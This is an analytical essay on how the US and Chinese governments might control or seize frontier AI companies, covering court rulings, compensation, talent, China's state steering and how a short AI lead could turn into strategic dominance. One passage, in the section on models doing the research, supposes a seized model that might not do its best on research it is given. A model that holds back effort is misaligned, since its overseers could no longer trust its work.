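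The ruling means the government can use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose terms of use get in its way, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the other designation and stops agencies from enforcing Trump's government-wide ban.

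An earlier ruling may be a better guide to what would happen in a seizure. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The final judgment came five and a half months later. Judges who reason this way might leave a president in control of a seized AI company for half a year, even if they eventually ordered him to return it.

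### What the owners would be paid

If Congress authorised a purchase, the owners could not refuse to sell. Eminent domain allows the government to take private property for public use, and the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation. An unsigned essay, *The Nationalization of AI Labs* (2026), says it is plausible but untested that frontier AI would count as a public use. The government could probably meet this requirement easily. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for economic development, and national defence is a far more traditional reason.

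The money is harder. Just compensation normally means what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. The September figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly $1.4 trillion and $2 trillion, can stand in for that price. For the defence budget, a reasonable figure is the $1.14 trillion in the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027, reported in Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. Dividing one by the other gives:

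| What the government buys | Price | Years of defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| 51% of OpenAI | $0.71 trillion | 0.6 |
| All of OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | 1.2 |
| All of Anthropic | $2 trillion | 1.8 |
| Both companies | $3.4 trillion | 3.0 |

These valuations are what the companies hoped investors would accept, and a court might decide on much less. Even at half these valuations, buying both companies would cost as much as a year and a half of defence spending. OpenAI alone would cost most of a year's defence budget, even at the record $1.5 trillion the administration wanted.

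The comparison exaggerates the burden in one way. Money spent on missiles is gone, but a government that borrowed $1.4 trillion to buy OpenAI would own a company worth that much, provided the company kept working. If the best staff left and customers followed, the government would be left with little more than buildings and model weights that were going out of date.

The government could more cheaply take only a copy of the weights and let the company keep operating. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government would owe compensation for the copy. Nobody knows how much, because there is no market where frontier companies sell their weights to governments.

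A less scrupulous government could try to lower a company's price before buying it. Anthropic told Lin's court that reinstating the Pentagon's measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. Owners would surely argue that the government should not pay less because of damage it had caused, and a court that had already found unlawful retaliation would probably take that argument seriously.

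When regulation only lowers a company's value, courts usually decide whether the government owes compensation by applying a test from the *Penn Central* case of 1978. They weigh the economic damage, the investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and companies often lose. A licensing regime that left Anthropic in business might therefore cost the Treasury nothing, which is another reason to expect the government to control AI companies without owning them.

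### What the government would have the next morning

The government could secure the weights quickly, but securing the data centres would be harder. AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud providers, so a government that seized Anthropic would mostly acquire contracts that it would then have to pay for. According to jhallard, the leading developers have committed to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing, on the assumption that investors would keep funding them.

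A government could seize all of an AI company's documents and still lack the judgement needed to decide which experiment to run next. Unlike steelmaking, frontier AI has no settled recipe for a new owner to follow. Researchers choose settings partly by hunch, and experiments sometimes work for reasons nobody can explain. When a training run that should have succeeded disappoints, finding out why can take a lot of investigation.

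Meta is the best evidence that this judgement is hard to buy. It offered top researchers from rival companies tens of millions of dollars each, but as of early 2026 it had still not rejoined the leaders. This is only one company, and it may have had other problems, but it had plenty of chips and its recruits joined willingly, without any military coercion.

Unwilling staff could leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich enough not to need a job. Congress could in theory conscript them, as it has conscripted soldiers. But refusal to work would be harder to detect in a researcher than in a soldier, because a researcher who deliberately holds back ideas looks much like one who is stuck.

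In jhallard's scenario, the company starts to decline before the government seizes it. The government compels Anthropic to retrain Claude, and the job takes twice as long as it should because people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four essential people resign within a month. Investors get scared, the company struggles to pay for its computing, and Washington has to rescue it. The rescue brings board seats and security clearances that slow the work further, and the government eventually controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

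One part of this has been partly tested, and the result was not what jhallard expected. After the confrontation with the Pentagon, investors valued Anthropic more highly than before, as the government pointed out in court. Lin attributed this to her preliminary injunction, which had kept the measures from taking effect. She may be right, but investors had seen a president try to drive the company out of all federal work, and they did not pull out. Seizure would be a much bigger shock, and nothing that happened in 2026 tests how staff would respond to it.

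The scenario also has the government pressuring a single company while its rivals stay free to hire. If Washington took over all the leading American developers at once, a researcher who resigned would have to go abroad or leave the field. By jhallard's own account, top researchers also care about the mission, which could help the government. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. A takeover might attract talented people if it followed a terrible AI-assisted attack, but it would drive them away if it followed a quarrel over contract terms.

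A seized company would have difficulty keeping foreign employees even if they wanted to stay. The June export order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and classified work would make the problem permanent, since security clearances normally go only to American citizens. Officials can bend such rules, as they did for Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

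The longer the government needed the company to stay ahead, the more the departures would matter. A seized model would keep its abilities, but competitors would continue to improve theirs. Epoch AI's estimates of how far Chinese and open-weight models trail suggest that other countries would have something as good within roughly four to seven months. That might be long enough for one hacking campaign, but for anything longer the government would need people willing to build the next model.

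A seizure that kept the company working would probably look like Truman's, with the same managers, the same pay and most of the same customers. The government would gain little beyond the final say over the company's decisions, and it could get most of that control by requiring a licence. If the worry is theft, the government doesn't need ownership. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of frontier companies as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision, which it could do without taking the companies from their shareholders.

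### If the models do the research

The objection that staff might resign assumes that people make the next model. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies, and if that continues, an AI company's capabilities will depend more on its weights and chips and less on its staff. If a project that once needed 1,000 researchers came to need only 50, a government could probably find 50 who were willing, and losing the other 950 might make little difference.

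This is a good reply, and it gets better as models do more of the work. It also explains why a seizure could suddenly become tempting. But the last 50 jobs would presumably be the hardest to automate, such as deciding which line of research to back or whether to trust a model's account of its own results. With so few people left, each resignation would do more damage to the project.

The model might not co-operate either. In jhallard's scenario, Claude refuses work that looks like automated killing or domestic surveillance, because training has built the refusals into its weights. The government could probably remove these refusals, since people with access to a model's weights have often done so with fairly modest retraining. Making sure that the retrained model was doing its best on the research would be harder, and jhallard expects the specialists in that problem to resign first.

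Faster research would also make any interruption more damaging. If models improved twice as fast, a company that spent three months reorganising under new management would lose as much progress as it used to make in six, and any developer the government had not seized would have its own AI researchers. Washington could avoid some of this by seizing every leading American company at once, which would take an act of Congress and a few trillion dollars, but it still would not control the leading companies in China.

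## How the Chinese state controls its AI companies

The Chinese government could take over DeepSeek or Moonshot with far less legal difficulty than the US government would face with OpenAI, but it has less reason to. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that Beijing already has so many ways to direct a private company that ownership would add little and might drive away the people who make the company valuable. He calls this "state steering". Many people in Washington think the Chinese state already controls these companies and that its lack of formal ownership hardly matters.

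### The instruments

**Model registration.** A company that wants to launch a generative AI service in China must first pass a government review of its safety and potential for abuse. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* notes that Chinese models refuse to answer questions about Taiwan, Tiananmen or Tibet. The review is probably the reason. Huang and Li's *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* reports that officials were in early talks about a stricter rule in July 2026. If a review found sensitive technology in a model, the developer might have to delay its release or keep it from certain users, such as foreigners. Such a rule would give Beijing a standing power like the one Washington used against Anthropic for 18 days in June.

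**Party organisations.** The Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with three or more party members, and Chinese company law requires businesses to support the branch's activities. The leading AI developers presumably have branches. But there seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of a branch overruling a leading developer's founders, so claims that the party runs these companies from the inside are inferences from how the system is designed.

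**State shareholdings.** According to OpenAI, state investors have put more than $1.4 billion into Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (Lamba, 2025, *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*). OpenAI competes with Zhipu for government customers abroad. In October 2026, DeepSeek took money from some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions in a funding round worth nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

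**Compute.** Beijing subsidises computing for AI companies and is building a national network to pool capacity across public and private data centres, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). The five-year plan that began in 2026 adds government purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor capacity and direct its use. RAND considers the state's allocation of chips inefficient.

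A larger problem for Beijing is that it cannot ration chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on such centres, which are full of Nvidia chips, Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts some of these data centres from serving Chinese companies. If Moonshot lost all of its overseas computing, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of about every six months, according to a person familiar with its operations. The US rule may give Beijing more control over these companies, because developers who lose Nvidia chips abroad will need Huawei chips at home, and the Chinese government has much more say over who gets those.

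**Procurement.** Between April and October 2025, the Chinese military's procurement website listed many requests for tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to a letter from nine US lawmakers described in Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge War Department to List Chinese Tech Firms* (2025). The agency that supervises the central government's state-owned companies is also pressing them to invest in computing and support AI projects in industry. A developer with customers like these has a commercial reason to build what the state wants, even without an order.

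In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Officials decide who needs approval based on how important they judge each person to be, not only on rank or employer. By September, the requirement covered some of these people's spouses and children, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources.

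The published law is narrower than the approval list that journalists describe, which requires no violation. A regulation from China's cabinet, the State Council (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no stated time limit, while other exit bans in the same article last from six months to three years. Officials need not notify the person if doing so could affect national security. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that the ban requires a violation, and that a person's job or employer is not enough by itself.

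The best-documented case of Chinese state control over an AI company is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. In July 2025 it closed its offices in China and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators. The founders may well have thought this put them outside Beijing's jurisdiction. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry opened an investigation into Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus. In March regulators summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, and later barred them from leaving the country, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The official announcement, in Xinhua's *China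 announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reasons. The prohibition was probably the first publicly reported one of a foreign AI acquisition under China's investment-review rules, according to Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

It was unclear at first how China would enforce its order to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus, since Manus was in Singapore and its staff had already moved into Meta's offices there. But Manus's two founders were in China and could not leave. ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced on 11 August that it was becoming independent again. The Chinese government had reversed a completed sale even though both companies were registered abroad and it owned no shares in either.

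Other start-ups responded when the securities regulator signalled that companies registered abroad would find it harder to get approval for a stock-market listing. Moonshot began discussing a restructuring with its lawyers, and StepFun started to dissolve its foreign structure. The planning agency's spokesman says it has "never required" technology companies to refuse foreign investment, according to Deng in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. That may be literally true, since the regulator's signal apparently prompted these moves without a formal requirement.

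### Steered companies or state assets

Triolo's argument for steering is mostly about talent. Frontier AI in China depends on private companies that compete hard and on young engineers who could work elsewhere. If the state took over a developer and its researchers left, or spent their time reporting to officials, the company could fall behind even with priority access to state computing. Triolo finds signs of this worry in Chinese policy documents, which repeatedly address pay, mobility between companies and institutes, and support for private business. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirms the importance of private companies to the system. Such laws are easy to pass, but the reasoning behind this one matches what jhallard expects would happen to a seized American company.

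In the foreword to a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They say state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing let these companies sustain heavy losses while offering models at prices American developers struggle to match. They describe open-weight releases as a deliberate policy to make the world depend on Chinese technology. Some American analysts are more concerned about adoption than control. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption of Chinese AI gives the party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

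The evidence of military work is strongest for Zhipu. The US Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist in January 2025 over allegations that it had helped the military with AI research, which Zhipu says "lacked factual basis". House investigators found that people linked to a Chinese military hacking unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* reports that four of the company's founders worked from 2018 to 2021 on a project to analyse social media and map connections between people. One of the funders was an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has since tied to China's main spy agency. Nobody has shown that the founders knew of the connection, and the project was worth 2.94 million yuan (about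 $400,000).

This doesn't prove that Zhipu builds systems for the military, but it makes Triolo's mid-2026 statement that there was "no evidence" of deep military involvement by Chinese AI companies look a little too confident. The case against DeepSeek is weaker. The lawmakers' letter cites a report by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, that DeepSeek has contracts with the military and other Chinese organisations worth tens of millions of yuan, or a few million dollars. The procurement notices are weak evidence of the company's role, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and build a military tool on them. According to Triolo, Anthropic has had engineers working inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, so if working with the security services made a company a state asset, Anthropic would qualify before DeepSeek did.

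The evidence from funding is also mixed. For years DeepSeek relied on money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and refused outside investors. It reversed that policy in 2026 because it needed more computing power and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. Liang put in about 20 billion of the first round's 50 billion yuan himself, which would keep him in charge, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Many people had expected the state's main semiconductor fund to lead that round. State institutions then joined the October round. The $1.4 billion invested in Zhipu is small beside the company's market value of $95 billion in June 2026, but early money buys a much bigger share than that comparison suggests. Shareholdings are a poor guide to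 state control in any case, as the example of Manus shows.

The founders' freedom is probably the best test of state control. Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted to make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. A company run by ministries would probably not say that, since the government's priority is getting AI into factories and hospitals. Liang and his peers seem to choose their own research and often give away the results. They are much less free to travel abroad or sell to a foreign buyer, and they may soon need permission to release their best models to foreigners.

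No leading Chinese developer is known to have refused a military demand and gone to court over it, as Anthropic did. The army may never have asked one for something it objected to, or nobody there may see any point in refusing. "Steering" is a better description than "state asset" of how these companies normally operate. But the American critics are probably right about a crisis, when few founders could refuse and expect to keep their companies.

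### When Beijing might take formal control

Triolo lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. One company or model becomes strategically indispensable and its owners resist official guidance, especially on military, security or social-governance uses.
2. A model causes a serious incident. It might help with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon, set off large-scale unrest, or spread politically sensitive information that regulators can't contain.
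3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or new sanctions threaten China's access to computing.
4. American or allied companies cross a dangerous threshold in ability while China still depends on private companies with other priorities. Triolo thinks this may be the most important condition.
5. The state loses control of computing because its leading companies rely on offshore data centres, foreign cloud services or foreign ownership structures that it finds unacceptable.

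Even then he expects formal expropriation to come last. Beijing would first tighten licensing, demand access to models, ration computing power, push companies into partnerships with state-owned enterprises or national laboratories, restrict foreigners' access, and tell companies what to do. It would take ownership only if these measures failed, or if a company had become both essential and unmanageable.

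The last two conditions are already partly met. Chinese developers train on offshore clusters, and many have foreign holding companies. Beijing responded by encouraging them to register at home, which fits Triolo's prediction. American companies arguably crossed a threshold with Mythos, and Chinese officials responded by discussing stricter reviews. The encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December may be a harder test, because they threaten every government's secrets.

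The first condition looks unlikely as long as several Chinese companies make models of similar quality. If one developer pulled far ahead, as could happen in an intelligence explosion, Beijing would have much more reason to take it over.

### Wide use or a race to superintelligence

China's stated goals for AI are mostly economic. Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, according to RAND. RAND also finds that Chinese officials talk about AI less abstractly than Americans do and are more concerned with manufacturing, health care and robots. The national "AI Plus" policy promotes AI across industry, public services and science. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution specialist, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and do not aim to achieve AGI.

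*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing for lasting dominance was created and promoted almost entirely by people connected to the United States. But the paper warns that China may feel forced to race if that story becomes widely accepted.

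China's actions in 2026 have already weakened one of the reasons the paper gave in October, that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race had not yet appeared. China restricted its researchers' travel, blocked a foreign purchase and debated limits on what its companies may release. These controls are still far looser than those on nuclear weapons. Beijing so far lets its companies publish their weights for Americans to download, which a government that expected superintelligence to decide who rules the world would presumably not allow.

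A secret programme would not appear in public documents, though one large enough to matter would be difficult to hide given how few advanced chips China has. Official priorities may also matter less than they seem to, because Liang is pursuing AGI whatever the five-year plan emphasises, and the state is now helping to pay for it. China could end up in a race because its companies entered one, even if its leaders never decided to compete.

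### How each government reads the other's controls

Triolo thinks the biggest danger is that each country will interpret the other's controls as preparation for military use. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will override a company's values once AI matters strategically. They can also point to the former NSA director on OpenAI's board and to American executives who keep comparing their products to nuclear weapons. To Beijing, the American AI industry can look like a state weapons programme with private shareholders. This interpretation overstates Washington's planning, given how much it improvised in 2026.

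In *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called the decision unusual in timing and force and explained that international competition in AI was entering a "white-hot stage". By holding founders in the country to undo the sale, the Chinese government looks to American lawmakers as if it already owns them.

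The misreadings also reinforce each other. Huang and Li report that after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June, Chinese regulators concluded that governments need tight control over powerful AI. In July the regulators were considering their own limits on foreign access to Chinese models, and in November the House committees cited those possible limits as a reason for Americans not to depend on the models. None of this required anyone to be planning an attack, and each government could point to something the other had actually done.

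## Whether a lead in AI would let one country dominate the rest

American and Chinese officials worry that if the other country's companies win the AI race, that country would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Chinese models trail American ones by only about half a year, so anyone who expects the leader to dominate has to explain how such a short lead could be enough.

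### How a head start could become dominance

The usual explanation runs like this:

1. An intelligence explosion begins in one country. A rival that started a few months behind loses ground every week, because it still depends on weaker models and on people.
2. The leader puts its models to other work. They run businesses, search foreign computer networks for weaknesses and design weapons.
3. The leader uses its new wealth and weapons before the rival can catch up.

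In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) concentrate on the second step. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They argue that AI agents turn capital into labour. A country's wealth and population used to limit how much work it could do, but a country with enough chips could add workers by running more copies of a model. They also think superintelligence would speed up every later weapons programme, and that a country that alone had it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. The comparison omits that smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies also helped Cortés.

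*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give someone a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military ability and undermined nuclear deterrents. If the improvement were gradual, other states would start their own projects and keep rough parity. This would roughly resemble the industrial revolution, which made Britain rich without letting it rule France or Germany.

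### What six months could be worth

People who forecast very fast technological progress often expect it to speed up about tenfold. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century of progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling and nobody agrees to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

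Suppose AI makes the leader's research ten times faster. In six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in five years. A rival that starts six months behind and works at the old pace spends those six months getting to where the leader began. It is then five years behind, measured at the old pace.

The general rule is simple. If the leader works at *s* times the old pace and the rival at *r* times, then after *t* months the gap, counted in months of earlier progress, is 6 + (*s* − *r*) × *t*. With *s* at ten and *t* at six, the result depends on the rival:

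| What the rival does | Gap after six months, in earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Works at the old pace | 60 months |
| Works at the old pace, then copies methods that close half the gap | 30 months |
| Speeds up five times | 36 months |
| Speeds up eight times | 18 months |
| Speeds up ten times | 6 months |
| Works at the old pace, but steals the leader's weights after five months | 9 months |

The theft row assumes that the thief can run the stolen model. The thief is level with the leader on the day of the theft, but over the next month the leader makes ten months of progress and the thief makes one. A thief with plenty of chips could do much better by using the stolen model to speed up its own research, but one with few chips would have to keep stealing newer models to keep up.

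These figures measure technological progress and can be misleading if read as calendar time. Once the rival has models as good as those the leader started with, it can also work ten times faster and make the same five years of progress in six months. By then the leader has advanced further, but it is still only six months ahead in calendar time. It has to either turn its advantage into something lasting within those six months or keep accelerating so that the rival never gets close.

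### How much AI has sped up research so far

The best measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff and saw internal data on training, computing and the scores of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

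METR's estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

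METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers that estimate very uncertain. People still run the research and mostly use the models as assistants.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's output is different from a company's progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has analyzed a similar problem with coding, where faster coding can help only up to a limit if other work is a strict bottleneck. A team that spends half its time on code and can't speed up the other half would at most double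 its output, even if coding took no time.

Some of METR's caveats suggest the true acceleration is smaller. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times and is not confident. Outsiders can't judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently believes rivals could copy at least some of what is making it faster.

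At twice the old pace, a lead of six and a half months equals about 13 months of earlier progress. That is useful in a commercial market and perhaps in a cyberattack, but it is far less than five years. The doubling was also measured at just one company, and nobody has shown that research can run at ten times the old pace.

### How far China trails

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones are fairly close together. In May, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than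 Before*. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

The latest estimate, which Tom's Hardware cited in late November, comes from Epoch AI and puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, but part of that gap comes from tests the firm had recently added, on which Chinese models do worse.

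The gap between American and Chinese companies can stay the same in months while growing in ability. If American companies have doubled their pace, a six-month lag now represents twice as much progress as it did in 2024. A steady lag would also mean that Chinese companies had sped up, since otherwise they would be falling further behind. They say their own models are accelerating their research. But the comparisons use released models, and the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. The gap between the best models inside each country's companies could therefore be wider than public tests show.

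Chinese companies have stayed within months of the Americans with far less computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that, on past trends, this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts the lead roughly in half.

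Chinese developers can distil only models that they can query, so a government that took over AI development and kept its best models secret would cut off most distillation. Its lead might then widen back towards 13 months. If AI were progressing at ten times the old pace, a 13-month lead would equal almost 11 years of progress at that old pace, rather than about five. Secrecy would also give spies more reason to steal the weights.

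Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates China's shortage of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the capacity of over 1.1 million H100s.

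Huawei does not publish these numbers, so Epoch AI worked them out mostly from satellite photographs. Its analysts counted and measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred that the chips used about 170 megawatts. They then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They also checked the power figure against the site's electrical substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

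Two sites are weak evidence of national totals. All the compute available to China, including smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres, equals about 4.6 million H100s, according to the Institute for Progress figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Horinger has less than 2% of that. The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with much of the growth coming from foreign cloud services, but Washington restricted those services in November.

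The comparison is better evidence about what holds China back. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian explains that power cannot make up for missing chips and memory. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would do only 40% as much computing. The shortage looks likely to last. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as it could get at home.

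A lead in chips may matter more for dominance than a lead in models. A rival with fewer chips can steal a model in a day, but it would then run far fewer copies. If AI agents become a country's researchers, programmers and weapons designers, a rival with a tenth of the chips would have about a tenth of the workforce.

### Why better models might not bring power quickly

Sceptics of dominance mostly accept that AI could speed up invention, but doubt that a country could build and use the inventions before others caught up. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues discuss, observes that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

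Data centres are a good example, because AI companies have more money and motivation to build quickly than almost anyone. The buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of construction to full operation. Six months is a quarter of that. Weapons usually take longer. The US Air Force ordered the B-21 bomber in 2015, and it first flew in 2023. An AI might design a much better aircraft in an afternoon, but people would still have to build it, test it and train the crews.

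This is a strong objection to the idea that the leading country could replace its armed forces within months. It applies less to software, which needs no factory, as the NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests. The leading country could also load better software into its existing drones and missiles. So a short lead would probably show up first in hacking, then in how well existing weapons work, and only much later in new hardware.

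Armed forces have another reason to move slowly, because nobody can count AI the way they count tanks, and tests of what models can do are often wrong. A government would have to stake its survival on its belief that it had a winning advantage, and generals might reasonably want to see the new weapons work first. A threat would succeed only if the rival also believed in the advantage. Rendall and colleagues worry about the opposite outcome, in which two countries go to war because both think they can win.

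Espionage could shorten a lead of any size. Stealing model weights is the quickest route, but a rival could also learn which methods work and skip the failed experiments. Researchers who change jobs carry some of that knowledge, though little of it is going to China for now. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to Qian.

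The last objection is that open-weight models follow too closely for anyone to stay far ahead. Epoch AI measured a four-month lag in early 2026, which is short at the present pace. If research ran ten times faster, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months did before, and the gap would grow unless the developers of open models sped up just as much. So far they have followed a leader whose products they can buy and study, so their record is weaker evidence that they could follow one that has stopped selling.

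### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States once had sole possession of a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, for a little over four years, from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. If research ran at ten times the old pace, a five-month lead in AI would be worth about as much as that four-year monopoly.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. President Truman supplied the city by air instead of threatening to use the bomb. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. The bomb probably made western Europeans feel safer, but much of America's great power in these years came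 from an economy that the war had left intact.

For most of this period, the United States had few atomic bombs. It had two at the end of 1945, 13 at the end of 1947 and about 170 at the end of 1949. In May 1949 a committee of American officers, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. The officers estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity. They did not think it would by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of western Europe.

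This reason also applies to any AI-designed weapon that has to be built in a factory. The first dozen missiles of a new type would be about as useful as Truman's first dozen atomic bombs. Software is an exception, because anyone with one copy of a cyberweapon can make a million more.

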